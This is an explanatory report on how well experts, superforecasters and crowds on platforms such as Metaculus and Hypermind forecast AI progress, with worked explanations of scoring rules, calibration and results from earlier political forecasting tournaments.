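# How far forecasters agree, and how accurate they are, on trend-like and event-like questions about AI

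## Question types, forecaster groups and scores

A forecaster gives either a probability that something will happen or a range of values for a quantity that nobody can measure yet. Researchers have gathered forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) from tournaments, which give participants a list of questions and rank them by accuracy; from platforms, websites where anyone can answer questions and revise their answers until the questions close; and from surveys of people who work in the field. The organisers can only compare forecasters with one another until the outcomes are known, when they can check the forecasts against what happened.

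According to a common summary of this work, AI experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding records on short-run questions) agree about where near-term trends are heading but disagree about catastrophe and policy. The summary relies on a distinction between kinds of question that most of the studies did not draw. It also describes how far the two groups agree, not how accurate they are.

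### Trend-like and event-like questions

A trend-like question is about the future value of a quantity with a measured history. AI examples include the market value of an AI company and the best score at the end of a given year on MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics problems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) covered MATH. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes questions about company valuations from the institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP).

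An event-like question asks whether or when something specific will happen. One example is whether a government will ban the training of some class of AI model before 2030. Another, from the XPT, is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. Forecasters facing a trend-like question can plot the series, extend it and consider what might change it. An event-like question may have no series to extend, so they have to look for comparable past cases or reason from causes.

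Some questions are both trend-like and event-like. Suppose the best score on a benchmark is 60% and has risen by ten points a year, and forecasters are asked when it will reach 90%. A forecaster who expects that pace to continue will answer three years from now, and one who expects fifteen points a year will answer two. The date depends on this trend, but it also depends on events, because a developer has to build the system, run it on the benchmark and publish the result.

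A question's type does not depend on the form of its answer. "Will the company's revenue exceed 50 billion dollars?" is trend-like, though it takes a yes or a no. "When will the first such ban take effect?" is event-like, though it takes a date. The organisers usually did not sort questions by type. *Forecasting tournaments* (2014), an account of the contest that made superforecasters known, describes more than 200 questions, on topics from oil prices to clashes in the East China Sea, all scored with one accuracy measure. The Forecasting Research Institute grouped its XPT results by subject, such as AI or climate technology. Readers of the results mostly apply the type labels afterwards, so the labels are provisional, and two careful readers may label a mixed question differently.

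The two types also differ in resolution, the ruling on how a question turned out. For a trend-like question, the organiser can often look up a published figure. GJ Open's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*, the rulebook of a public forecasting platform, specifies that the first figure released counts, even if it is later revised. For an event-like question, someone may have to judge whether an occurrence qualifies. GJ Open acknowledges that narrow criteria make rulings clearer but can miss important ways in which an event might unfold. One man decides how the Bostrom question resolves, so forecasters have to predict his opinion as well as the technology.

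### Who makes the forecasts

The name "superforecasters" comes from the Good Judgment Project, a team in a forecasting tournament that the research wing of the US intelligence community sponsored from 2011 to 2015. Thousands of volunteers gave probabilities on more than 500 questions. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) reports that the project picked out the top 2% at the end of each year and put them in teams together. Their accuracy stayed high year after year, when it should have fallen back towards the average if their scores had been due to luck. The case for listening to superforecasters therefore rests on their track record, which AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* describes as covering geopolitical events months to a year ahead. We can't tell from that record whether their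 skill extends to questions about AI or to forecasts for the year 2100.

Organisers recruit domain experts for their knowledge of the subject. An AI researcher may know which methods are close to working and on which benchmarks models already score near the maximum, but she usually has no scored forecasting record. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, call the XPT's experts "specialists" and its superforecasters "generalists". The tournament covered several fields, so some of its "specialists", such as those in pandemics, are laymen on AI.

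There is a statistical reason to expect crowds on forecasting platforms to be accurate. Mellers and colleagues explain that independent forecasters often make uncorrelated errors, which tend to cancel in an average. Metaculus, a large forecasting platform, publishes a "Community Prediction", the time-weighted median of its users' forecasts, and its *Scores FAQ* describes this median as better than most of the users who contribute to it. But errors cancel only to the extent that they are independent. If everyone has read the same over-optimistic article, the median is over-optimistic too. Comparing a crowd's median with one expert's answer also partly measures the effect of combining many forecasts, so a fair test compares the crowd's median with the median of a group of experts.

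### Scoring a yes-or-no forecast

A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into a number, and it should reward honesty. Statisticians call a rule proper if forecasters get their best expected score by stating their real beliefs. The Brier score and the log score are both proper. A rule that scored forecasters by the probability they gave to the actual outcome would not be. Metaculus gives the example of forecasting whether a fair die will show a six. Under this rule, the honest answer, about 17%, scores 0.72 on average, while an answer of 5% scores 0.80, so a forecaster does better by exaggerating.

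The Brier score is the squared gap between the stated probability p and the outcome y, where y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

Brier score = (p − y)²

Lower is better, and a constant answer of 50% earns 0.25. The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened:

Log score = ln(p) if the event happens, ln(1 − p) if it does not

Here higher is better, and the best possible value is zero. (Some authors put a minus sign in front, among them Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, and then lower is better.)

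In an invented example, a forecaster gives a 20% chance that a particular country will require a licence for training large AI models by the end of 2027. If it does, her Brier score is (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64 and her log score is ln 0.2 = −1.61. If it does not, her Brier score is 0.04 and her log score is ln 0.8 = −0.22. A forecast of 50% would score 0.25 and −0.69 either way.

Published Brier scores use different scales, so they can't always be compared directly. GJ Open adds the squared errors for "yes" and "no", which doubles every score on a binary question. If the event happens, a 70% forecast scores 0.18 there, against 0.09 under the formula above. Mellers and colleagues mix up the two scales when they write out the doubled formula for a 60% forecast but print the undoubled results, 0.16 and 0.36. Metaculus and GJ Open also average a user's score over the life of a question, which benefits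 people who update as news arrives, while a survey score is based on a single answer from a single day.

The Brier and log scores differ mainly for forecasts near 0% or 100%. By Metaculus's figures, moving from 99% to 99.9% improves the log score by 0.009 if the forecaster is right and worsens it by 2.3 if she is wrong. A forecaster who gives 0% to something that happens gets a log score of minus infinity, but the worst possible Brier score is finite. Metaculus prefers the log score for this reason, because it cares about rare events with large consequences. It also restricts binary forecasts to between 0.1% and 99.9%.

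The log score and the Brier score can rank the same forecasters differently. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) gives an example in which Brazil wins a football match. One forecaster had given 50% to a win, 30% to a draw and 20% to a loss; another had given 55%, 45% and zero. The second has the better log score, which depends only on the probability given to the actual result. The first has the slightly better Brier score, because he spread the remaining probability more evenly over the other two results. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that no amount of data removes such conflicts when the forecasters are imperfect, so a ranking always depends partly on the choice of scoring rule.

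### Scoring a number, and checking calibration

For a quantity, the forecaster states a whole distribution. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) compares it with the value y that came true:

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx

F(x) is the probability that the forecaster gave to a value of x or less, and the second term is 1 if the true value is x or less and 0 otherwise. The formula computes the Brier score for the yes-or-no question "Will the value be at most x?" at every possible threshold x and adds up the results.

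Suppose that a forecaster gives 25% to a benchmark score of 70, 50% to a score of 80 and 25% to a score of 90, and the true score is 85. Below 70 and above 90 she was certain and right, so those thresholds cost nothing. The rest look like this:

| Thresholds | Her probability of "at most x" | Truth | Squared gap | Width | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 to 80 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.0625 | 10 | 0.625 |
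| 80 to 85 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.5625 | 5 | 2.8125 |
| 85 to 90 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.0625 | 5 | 0.3125 |

The total is a CRPS of 3.75 points, and lower is better. For a single-number forecast, the CRPS is the distance between the forecast and the true score, so a forecast of 80 would have had a CRPS of 5. Expressing uncertainty gave a better result here, but if the true score had been exactly 80, the single-number forecast would have had a perfect CRPS of 0 and the distribution 1.25.

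In this form a trend-like question is a set of event-like ones, so the two types differ in their measured history rather than in the mathematics. However, the CRPS is in the same units as the question, so scores in benchmark points cannot be meaningfully added to scores in billions of dollars. *Local scale invariance and robustness of proper scoring rules* (2019) shows that plain averages of the CRPS can rank forecasting models in unintuitive ways. Studies that pool numeric questions therefore have to standardise them first, and the method they choose can affect the ranking.

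Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. To measure it, one sorts a forecaster's answers by the probability she stated. If n answers of probability p turn out true with frequency f, then over N answers in all

Miscalibration = (1/N) × the sum over groups of n(p − f)²

and zero is perfect. A forecaster can reach zero without knowing much. Imagine 100 questions, of which ten resolve "yes". Someone who answers 10% every time is perfectly calibrated, with an average Brier score of 0.09. Someone else answers 30% on twenty of the questions, six of which come true, and 5% on the other eighty, four of which come true. She is perfectly calibrated too, but her Brier score is 0.08, because she could tell the likelier cases from the less likely. Statisticians call that second ability discrimination. *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (2020) describes how both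 appear on a chart of observed frequency against stated probability: departures from the diagonal indicate poor calibration, and long flat stretches indicate weak discrimination.

All this takes many resolved questions. A single forecast of 4% for a catastrophe cannot be well or badly calibrated by itself.

### Measuring agreement

Comparisons between two groups usually start with their medians, or middle answers. When probabilities are small, using the median instead of the mean can change the result substantially. If five forecasters gave answers of 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 30%, the median would be 1% and the mean would be 7.3%, mostly because of the 30% answer.

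The spread within a group matters as much as the difference between groups, and researchers often report it as the range that holds the middle half of the answers. If the experts' median is 4% but their middle half runs from 0.5% to 15%, then a quarter of the experts answered 0.5% or less, and the experts may differ more from one another than the groups' medians do.

Odds are better than percentage points for comparing small probabilities. The odds of an event are p/(1 − p), and the odds ratio between two groups is one group's odds divided by the other's. If superforecasters give an event a 0.5% chance and experts give it 4%, their odds are 0.00503 and 0.0417, and the ratio is 8.3. If the forecasts are instead 50% and 53.5%, the gap is still 3.5 points, but the odds are 1 and 1.15, so the ratio is only 1.15. In the first case, superforecasters expect the event once in 200 such situations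 and experts expect it once in 25, so an insurer who believed the experts would charge eight times the premium, while in the second case hardly any decision would change.

If the higher figure in each pair is the true probability, stating the lower one worsens the expected Brier score by 0.0012 in both cases. It worsens the expected log score by about 0.049 in the first case and 0.0025 in the second, about a twentieth as much. Someone who measures disagreement in percentage points or Brier scores will therefore tend to find little of it on questions about catastrophes.

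This matters for the common summary because agreement on numeric questions can also be measured by comparing median forecasts. Suppose two groups' medians for a company's revenue are 40 and 44 billion dollars. These medians are close, but the first group may give a 2% chance to revenue above 60 billion and the second 10%, an odds ratio of 5.4. Groups whose medians agree on a trend can therefore disagree about its tail nearly as sharply as other groups do about a disaster, and readers can't detect this from published medians alone.

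Agreement between groups is evidence that they are right only if they reached their views separately and in different ways. In the XPT, for example, both groups underestimated the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters expected it to cost 4.50 dollars a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected 3.50, but the actual figure was 7.50. When groups disagree, at least one must be wrong, but a single outcome may not show which. If a catastrophe that one group put at 0.5% and the other at 4% does not happen, their Brier scores are 0.000025 and 0.0016, both close to the perfect score of 0. For events decades away, organisers sometimes use reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting what other forecasters will say. This gives people a reason to think hard, but it directly measures their knowledge of other people's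 opinions.

### From a good score to skill

A low Brier score may only mean that the questions were easy. If two of 100 unlikely disasters occur, a forecaster who gave each one a 10% chance has an average Brier score of 0.026, far better than the 0.25 from always saying 50%. Someone who said 1% every time, without reading the questions, would score even better, at 0.020. Metaculus compares its users with this kind of chance baseline, using 50% for a binary question and a flat distribution for a numeric one, and calls the flat version "pretty easy to beat".

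To set a harder test, researchers usually compare forecasts with two baselines. The no-change forecast assumes that a quantity stays where it is, or that a rare event does not occur. Under the log score, it must give the event some small probability, or it would receive an infinite penalty if the event happened. Trend extrapolation assumes that the quantity keeps changing at its recent rate. Individual participants in the XPT did not beat either baseline on the questions that had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the questions, many of which concerned improbable events that did not happen or slow-moving quantities that continued as before.

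The skill score expresses the comparison as one number, 1 minus the ratio of the forecaster's error to the baseline's. Zero means no improvement on the baseline, and a negative value means the forecaster did worse. The skill score is convenient for reporting, but skill scores are in general not proper even when the underlying score is. The analyst also still has to choose a baseline, and the result depends on that choice. Suppose a company's revenue in three successive years was 10, 20 and 40 billion dollars, a forecaster predicts 70 billion for the fourth year, and the actual figure is 78 billion. Her error is 8 billion. A baseline that assumes no change misses by 38 billion, which gives her a skill score of 0.79. A baseline that adds another 20 billion misses by 18 billion, which lowers her score to 0.56. A baseline that doubles revenue again misses by only 2 billion, which lowers her score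 to −3.

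## What forecasting tournaments had shown before AI questions

In 2022, the best-known evidence about forecasting skill came from Expert Political Judgment and the Good Judgment Project, two projects on world politics that the psychologist Philip Tetlock worked on. Tetlock had also collected forecasts in 1988 and 1997 for up to 25 years ahead. Nobody could finish scoring these until 2022. *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) analyses the results.

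### Expert Political Judgment

Over almost 20 years, Tetlock asked people who made their living by commenting or advising on politics and economics to predict how events would turn out. He published the results in a book, *Expert Political Judgment*, in 2005. *Forecasting tournaments* puts the total at about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts. (Accounts that give more than 82,000 probably count each possible outcome of a question separately.)

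According to a summary of the book, also titled *Expert Political judgment*, each question had three possible outcomes, and the expert divided ten points among them according to how likely each seemed. A question might be whether a government would lose, keep or strengthen its position at the next election, or whether economic growth would be below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%. The election question is event-like and the growth question is trend-like, although Tetlock did not use those labels.

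The average expert did slightly better than random guessing and slightly worse than simple rules that always predicted more of the same, according to *About this Issue*, an introduction to the findings in the online magazine *Cato Unbound*. Tetlock and colleagues reject many readers' conclusion that experts do no better than chimpanzees throwing darts, but they confirm that experts forecasting in their own field struggled to beat experts from other fields. The experts also had trouble beating extrapolation from past rates when they predicted changes of leader, changes of policy and macroeconomic indicators. Changes of leader and policy are event-like and macroeconomic indicators are trend-like, so the experts had difficulty with both kinds of question.

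Two features of the design limit what the book can tell us about the best achievable accuracy. Tetlock had to promise the experts anonymity to get them to take part, so nobody could win or lose in public. *Forecasting tournaments* acknowledges that he did not design the study to bring out their best performance. He also had no proven forecasters to compare them with because, as *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* points out, nobody had yet identified any skilled amateurs. Among the experts, those who were comfortable with ambiguity and drew on many ideas, whom Tetlock called foxes, outperformed the hedgehogs, who preferred quick and definite conclusions.

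### The Good Judgment Project

The Good Judgment Project set out to find good forecasters and help them improve. Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, studied 743 volunteers who took part in both of the project's first two years and made at least 30 predictions. All had at least a bachelor's degree, and almost two thirds had some postgraduate training, so they were more educated than the general public.

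The tournament's sponsor chose the 199 questions. Some were event-like, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear device in the first three months of 2012. Others were trend-like, such as whether the price of Brent crude oil would exceed $115 by a given date. Questions stayed open for 109 days on average and 418 days at most. Each time a question closed, the project recalculated everyone's scores, so forecasters could see how they were doing and adjust.

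The volunteers averaged 0.30 on the doubled version of the Brier score, much better than the 0.53 they would have scored by giving every outcome the same probability. To test whether the differences between forecasters were due to luck, Mellers and colleagues compared each forecast with other people's forecasts on the same question, so that nobody gained by choosing easy questions. After the first 25 questions had closed, they picked the 100 best and 100 worst forecasters and followed both groups through the remaining questions. The gap between the groups lasted for the rest of the two years, so a few months of results were enough to identify people who would keep doing well. The gap averaged 0.54 standard deviations, which is about half the typical spread of scores on a single question but nearly twice the spread of the forecasters' overall averages (0.29).

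In the second year, the superforecasters made up five teams of 12. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016), a blog review of Tetlock's later book on superforecasters, reports that forecasters' accuracy in one year correlated at about 0.65 with their accuracy in the next, and that about 70% of the first year's superforecasters kept that status in the second.

The correlation gives a rough estimate of how much of the difference between forecasters was skill. If a forecaster's score each year is the sum of a stable part and luck, and luck matters equally in both years, the correlation between the two years equals the stable part's share of the variation. About 65% of the differences in a year's scores would then be stable and 35% would be luck. Ability alone probably accounts for less than 65%, because many forecasters kept the same training and working arrangements from one year to the next,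 and some people always put in more effort than others.

By the same arithmetic, a correlation of 0.65 means that people who scored two standard deviations better than average in one year should score about 1.3 better in the next. Yet *Forecasting tournaments* reports that the superforecasters as a group did not fall back at all. They most likely improved once they had strong teammates, which made up for the luck they lost. Knowing that the project had labelled them "super" may also have helped, but its researchers had not yet tested how well ordinary forecasters would do with the same label. The superforecasters' results are good evidence that such teams stay accurate, but they overstate how much of that accuracy a person would keep in a different setting.

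Mellers and colleagues sorted the questions by world region, by answer format and by whether they stayed open for a short, medium or long time. Forecasters who did well in one category tended to do well in the others, and in each sorting a single underlying factor captured a large proportion of the variation. This is the project's best evidence for general forecasting skill. But all the questions were about politics and economics, and even the "long" ones lasted about a year at most. The analysis also compares forecasters with one another, so it doesn't measure how quickly everyone's accuracy fell as the horizon lengthened. Mellers and colleagues also didn't sort the questions into trend-like and event-like ones.

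Part of the forecasters' skill was knowledge of the subject. Scores on a test of current affairs correlated with accuracy at about 0.22, the same as scores on intelligence tests. Each accounts for only about 5% of the variation between forecasters, so neither is very useful for identifying the most accurate one. Still, the result suggests that good political forecasters would lose some of their advantage on questions about machine learning, where political knowledge is less relevant.

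The project's success also depended heavily on how it combined forecasts. According to *Forecasting tournaments*, recruiting and keeping better forecasters accounted for only about 10% of its forecasters' lead over those in the other research programmes. Training people to avoid biases gave them an advantage of about 10% over people without training, and working in teams or prediction markets gave about 10% over working alone. Better statistical methods of averaging improved on a plain average of the forecasts by 35%. These methods gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, and they made the average more extreme, on the reasoning that a crowd has more information than its plain average reflects.

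### Nuclear weapons and national borders over 25 years

Very little evidence existed about longer horizons. *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, a review of past exercises by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, found that many old forecasts were too vague to score and that few came with probabilities. The forecasts that Tetlock and colleagues scored in 2022 avoided both problems. They came from side exercises to Expert Political Judgment, with 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Both groups gave the probability that each of 21 candidates would declare itself a nuclear power, backed by at least one verified test explosion, within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also answered 40 questions about whether national borders would change through secession, force or negotiation.

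Tetlock and colleagues counted people as specialists if the subject was central to their work or they had published on it. By that standard there were four nuclear specialists in 1988 and eleven in 1997, and nine specialists on borders. The rest were well-educated generalists.

Tetlock and colleagues' questions about nuclear status and borders are all event-like, because each is about whether a particular thing will happen to a particular country. The study is still the closest earlier test of the contrast between trends and events, because these subjects, which they call "slow-motion variables", changed slowly enough for past rates to be informative.

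The table gives average Brier scores on the undoubled scale. The no-change forecast assigns every event a probability of zero, while the base-rate forecast uses the frequency with which such events actually occurred, which nobody could have known in advance.

| Subject and horizon | Share that changed | No-change forecast | Base-rate forecast | Generalists | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
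| Nuclear, 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear, 10 years | 10% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear, 25 years | 12% | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 10% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 13% | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 23% | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Specialists forecast more accurately than generalists on nuclear weapons, clearly so at 10 and 25 years, but not on borders at any horizon. At 25 years, nuclear specialists had a skill score of about 0.6 relative to a no-change forecast, and generalists had about 0.3. On borders, both groups had about 0.35. As the horizon lengthened, errors grew about two and a half times as fast on borders as on nuclear weapons.

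The nuclear specialists were better mainly at distinguishing countries that would go nuclear from those that would not, since both groups were well calibrated. For the countries that did go nuclear within 25 years, the specialists had given an average probability of 72% and the generalists 52%. For those that did not, the averages were 9% and 13%. The specialists were also wrong less often when they gave a probability above 50%, 23% of the time against 45% for the generalists. But on borders, the specialists had given slightly lower probabilities than the generalists to the changes that took place, 37% against 41% at 25 years.

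Tetlock and colleagues suggest that well-understood engineering determines what it takes to build a bomb, while political science has no comparably firm principles for predicting when borders will move. One forecaster wrote in 1997 that India and Pakistan were close to declaring themselves nuclear powers and that North Korea was five to ten years away. India and Pakistan tested in 1998 and North Korea in 2006.

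Tetlock and colleagues find that the specialists' advantage remains among hard cases, and they argue from this that it did not come only from following the news and ruling out countries such as Brazil and Sweden. Their narrowest set of hard cases is not a fair test, because it contains only the three countries that went nuclear, so anyone who gave high probabilities would do well on it. The advantage in wider sets that include Iran, Iraq, Syria and Libya is more convincing evidence.

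The bigger weakness is the small amount of data. The nuclear result depends on India, Pakistan and North Korea, the only countries that changed status. The significance test treats 126 combinations of country, year of forecast and horizon as separate observations, although many concern the same country and the same event. The forecasters also spent only about a minute on each country and had to answer in steps of ten percentage points. As a result, 65% of their answers were zero. A forecaster who put the risk at 0.5% and one who put it at 4% would both have answered zero.

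The 1997 group also gave probabilities for the use of nuclear weapons in combat, the closest this record comes to a question about catastrophe. The nuclear specialists gave an average of 5% for the next ten years and the generalists gave 13%, but the two groups almost agreed about the next hundred years, at 40% and 42%. No nuclear war has occurred, so the specialists have the better scores so far. Tetlock and colleagues calculated that if one had broken out before 2007, the specialists' average Brier score over the 10-year and 25-year questions would have been worse than the generalists', at 0.85 against 0.73. The ranking therefore depends on whether a single event happened, and the specialists' good record on which countries would build nuclear weapons can't settle whether they were right about war.

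### The distance from politics to AI

By 2022, there was strong evidence that some people forecast political events a few months ahead better than others, and that a modest number of resolved questions is enough to identify them. Those forecasters got frequent feedback, but someone who gives a probability for an AI catastrophe by 2100 will get none. Even a question that closes in 2030 is open for several times as long as the longest one Mellers and colleagues studied. Later research had to test whether the skill carries over to AI questions.

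The older results also justified taking simple extrapolation seriously as an alternative to expert judgment, but they did not show which kind of extrapolation to use. In politics and economics, most things change slowly, so predicting no change and extending the trend usually give similar forecasts. For an AI benchmark that improves every year, the two methods soon give very different forecasts.

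It was even less clear whom to believe when specialists and superforecasters disagree about AI. If Tetlock and colleagues are right about why the nuclear specialists did better, AI researchers should have an advantage on questions that depend mainly on engineering, such as what a system will be able to do, and little or none on questions about legislation. But this generalises from a single contrast between two subjects, which they published only after the first large AI tournament. Neither their generalists nor the people in Expert Political Judgment were superforecasters. Slate Star Codex does report that the Good Judgment Project's superforecasters did 30% better than intelligence analysts who had access to classified information. But the project submitted a combined answer from many forecasters, so that figure reflects the benefits of pooling as well as the forecasters' skill. It also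 concerns politics, where the superforecasters had already proved themselves.

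## Metaculus and Hypermind forecasts of AI, 2020 to 2023

Some of the earliest scored forecasts about AI came from Metaculus and from Hypermind, a website that pays forecasters for accuracy. Most of the questions were about measured quantities, such as benchmark scores, computing costs and numbers of research papers, so the forecasts provide much more evidence on trend-like questions than on event-like ones.

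### Four benchmarks on Hypermind

In August 2021, Berkeley professor Jacob Steinhardt's research group opened a contest on Hypermind. Participants forecast the best published score on four benchmarks at the end of June in each of the next four years. MATH and MMLU test language models, and MMLU is a collection of multiple-choice exams from high-school to professional level. Something Something v2 tests whether a model can recognise what is happening in a video. The adversarial version of CIFAR-10 tests whether an image classifier can correctly classify pictures altered to fool it.

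Steinhardt (2022), in *AI Forecasting One Year In*, compared the first year's forecasts with the results:

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result | Result outside the 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | Yes |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | Yes |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% | No |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | 70.4% | 66.6% | No |

Two of the four results fell outside the forecasters' 90% intervals, when only about one in ten should. On MATH, the best score in 2021 was 6.9%, and the forecasters did not expect 52% until June 2025. Models nearly reached 52% in the first year. Progress was slower than forecast only on adversarial CIFAR-10.

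The 50.3% score on MATH came from Minerva, a Google language model, and Google published it on 30 June 2022, the day of the deadline. The previous record was about 7%, so if Google had published a day later, the forecast would have been 6 points too high instead of 38 points too low.

Steinhardt considered whether the forecasters had been careless or the website had restricted them. The prizes averaged only about $20 per person per question, and Hypermind limited how wide a distribution a forecaster could enter. Eli Lifland, an experienced forecaster who took part, thought the MMLU result might have fallen outside his interval because of this limit. The limit does not explain the MATH result, since Lifland had not reached it on that question. Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good track record, for a MATH forecast made with software that did not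 have the limit. Samotsvety put the chance of a score above 50.3% in 2026 at only about one in four.

Steinhardt believed that most machine-learning researchers would have done even worse. He had found the forecast of 52% by 2025 surprisingly high. But he hadn't recorded his own forecasts in advance and knew of no other researcher who had, so we can't tell from the contest whether domain experts or professional forecasters were more accurate.

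### The second year

In July 2022 Steinhardt registered his own forecasts for June 2023. His group spent an hour looking up past rates of progress and listing ways models might improve (Steinhardt, 2022, *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023*). The MATH record had risen by about 2.9 points a month, which would have taken it to 85.1%. Progress on other benchmarks had usually slowed after an early jump, so he assumed 60% of that pace and got 71%. He then raised his median to 73%, partly because Metaculus users forecast 74%.

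The table compares the forecasts with two baselines. In one, the extrapolation, progress continues at the past pace Steinhardt estimated (1.2 points a month for MMLU).

| Forecast for June 2023 | MATH | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 50.3% | 67.5% |
| Trend extrapolation | 85.1% | 81.9% |
| Hypermind median, July 2022 | 64.1% | 72.5% |
| Metaculus median, July 2022 | 74% | about 82% |
| Steinhardt's median | 73% | 82% |
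| Result | 69.6% | 86.4% |

On MATH, everyone beat both baselines. On MMLU, Steinhardt and Metaculus did about as well as the plain extrapolation. Hypermind's forecasters did much worse, although they could revise their answers until 14 August, four weeks after Steinhardt finalized his. The MMLU result again fell far outside their distribution. In *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (2023), Steinhardt ranks Metaculus slightly ahead of himself and puts Hypermind last.

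This ranking relies on very little evidence. Both records came from GPT-4, one of them after extra training on mathematics, so the two results were not independent. The researchers who set the MATH record had also reached a score about ten points higher by selecting better among the model's answers, but that result did not count because they had used training data that the rules excluded. If it had counted, Hypermind's forecasters would have missed badly on both benchmarks.

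Metaculus's users still underestimated progress over longer periods. In July 2022, their median forecast for the best MATH score was 83% for June 2024 and 88% for June 2025. The best score had reached 94.8% by January 2025, according to a separate Metaculus question by Barnett (2021). Forecasters in the XPT also underestimated progress on MATH and MMLU, superforecasters more than experts, according to the Forecasting Research Institute.

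### Benchmarks, computing, markets and publications

Benchmarks are only one kind of trend. In 2019 Open Philanthropy had commissioned a wider set of 111 questions, which Metaculus ran as a tournament with prizes. The questions looked between six months and more than six years ahead. By June 2023, 69 of them had resolved, and an analyst at Open Philanthropy scored the forecasts. The tournament did not use the label, but all four of its categories are trend-like:

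| Category | Examples | Outcome compared with the forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | Best scores on text and image tests | Faster progress |
| Computing | Chip performance per dollar, total power of the top 500 supercomputers | Slower progress |
| Publications | Papers in a branch of machine learning by a given date | Fewer papers |
| Economic indicators | Market value of technology companies | Slightly lower, possibly by chance |

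The analyst checked for bias by noting where each true value fell in the forecast distribution. If forecasts are unbiased and calibrated, these positions spread evenly from bottom to top. A statistical test detected no departure from an even spread across all 69 questions. The errors on benchmarks went in the opposite direction from those on computing and publications, and the two largely cancelled.

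The analyst doubts that the data can support one interpretation, which is that models improve quickly on well-defined tests while investment, attention and practical effects lag behind. Most of the top supercomputers run numerical simulations instead of training AI, and the number of papers in a six-month period depends on conference deadlines. Most of the questions came due before or very soon after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

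The forecasters' ranges were also too narrow. When a forecast was too optimistic, the true value was more likely to be below the 10th percentile of the distribution than between the 10th and the 50th. If the forecasts were calibrated, values between the 10th and 50th percentiles would be four times as common as values below the 10th. An earlier analysis of Metaculus's AI questions, from July 2021, found the same problem. Of 16 numeric results, eight showed faster progress than forecast and eight slower, but only two fell within the middle half of the distribution, compared with the eight or so expected from calibrated forecasts. Both were counts of papers, which may be easier to extrapolate.

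### What a log score of 0.701 means

The tournament's forecasts had an average log score of 0.701 when the questions closed, compared with 2.17 for all resolved numeric questions on Metaculus. For a numeric question, this score compares the probability density that the forecast gave to the true value with that of a flat distribution over the question's whole range. A score of zero means no improvement on the flat distribution. If Metaculus used natural logarithms here, a typical tournament forecast gave the true value about twice the density that the flat distribution did, and a typical forecast on the whole site gave it almost nine times the flat density.

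However, the score also depends on the range the question's author chose. Suppose a forecaster spreads her probability evenly over a band 20 points wide, and the true value falls inside it. If the question allows answers from 0 to 100, her density is five times that of a uniform forecast over the whole range, and she scores ln 5 = 1.61. If it allows answers from 0 to 200, the same forecast scores ln 10 = 2.30. The difference of 0.69 is about as large as the tournament's average score.

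Many of the tournament's questions also closed more than a year before they resolved, which is unusual on Metaculus, so forecasters had less information when they made their last forecasts. The analyst suggests that the AI questions may have been harder or attracted less effort. The scores can't be used to distinguish these explanations from a lack of skill.

About 70% of the forecasts had a positive score. This is better than it sounds, because even a forecaster who knew the exact probabilities would not reach 100%. If the question were the total of two fair dice, this forecaster would give 2, 3, 4, 10, 11 and 12 each a lower probability than a flat distribution over the eleven possible totals does. One of those six totals comes up on a third of throws, so the forecaster would get a positive score only two-thirds of the time.

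Results were better on a smaller set of Metaculus questions from late 2019 and early 2020, with an average score of 1.766 on 11 numeric questions. The forecasters were a mix of top Metaculus users and AI safety experts. Because the questions were different and there were only 11, we can't tell whether the experts were the reason for the better results.

### The dispute over yes-or-no questions

As of March 2023, Metaculus's Community Prediction had an average Brier score of 0.237 on yes-or-no questions in the site's "artificial intelligence" category, close to the 0.25 for always answering 50%. Its average for all questions was 0.126.

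Metaculus (2023) replied in May that this category contained only some of its AI questions. Across all the relevant categories, it counted 64 resolved binary questions, on which the Community Prediction scored 0.207. It also reported a score of 0.182 for the "Metaculus Prediction", a second aggregate that gives more weight to users with good records and makes the combined forecast more extreme.

Metaculus argued that 0.207 could be a respectable score on hard questions. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who gives an event a probability of p has an expected Brier score of p(1 − p), which is worse than 0.207 when p is between about 30% and 70%. In almost a quarter of Metaculus's simulations, a perfectly calibrated crowd with the same forecasts scored worse than 0.207.

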